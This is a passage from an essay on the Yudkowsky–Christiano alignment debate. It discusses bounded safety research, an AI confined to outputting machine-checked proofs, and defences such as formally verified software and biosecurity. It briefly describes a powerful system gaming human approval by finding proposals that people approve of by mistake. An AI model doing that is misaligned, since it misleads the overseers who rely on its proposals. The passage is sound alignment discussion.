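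Yudkowsky doubts that this works for alignment. In the Arbital discussion, he predicted that a powerful system searching for proposals people approve of would tend to find ones they approve by mistake. Christiano concedes that companies can probably build profitable AI without solving alignment, so failures won't make researchers notice a wrong answer in time. Safety research is also hard to turn into a bounded task, because nobody can write down in advance what a finished solution looks like. Parts of it have a clear end, such as finding an input that makes a given model misbehave or proving a stated theorem.

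Arbital discusses an extreme case of the second kind, an AI so confined that it can only output proofs for a machine to check. The entry found no obvious way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are true. Such proofs would be one contribution among many to a large field. The October 2026 results make that kind of AI look realistic, but they don't resolve this objection. It is still an assumption that bounded safety research could fully solve alignment.

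Stronger defences have better evidence behind them. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, an essay on the same debate, uses the term "AI defense system" instead of "pivotal act" because it leaves open what form the protection would take. Securing software could be a large part of such a system. A detection tool that finds smaller sites loses its value as training gets cheaper, but a proof that a library can't crash on any permitted input stays true however cheap or capable the attacker's AI becomes, as long as nobody changes the code and the model of the computer is accurate.

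That would help against attacks like Epoch AI's on Firefox. Defenders would have to extend the method from single libraries to complete browsers and operating systems, which are far larger, and to properties more complicated than not crashing. They would also have to install the repaired versions, since attackers can study a published fix before most users have it. Formal proofs do nothing against an engineered disease. People would need vaccines, better air filtration and early warning for that. AI could help with some of that work one defined job at a time, but factories and hospitals would have to finish it.
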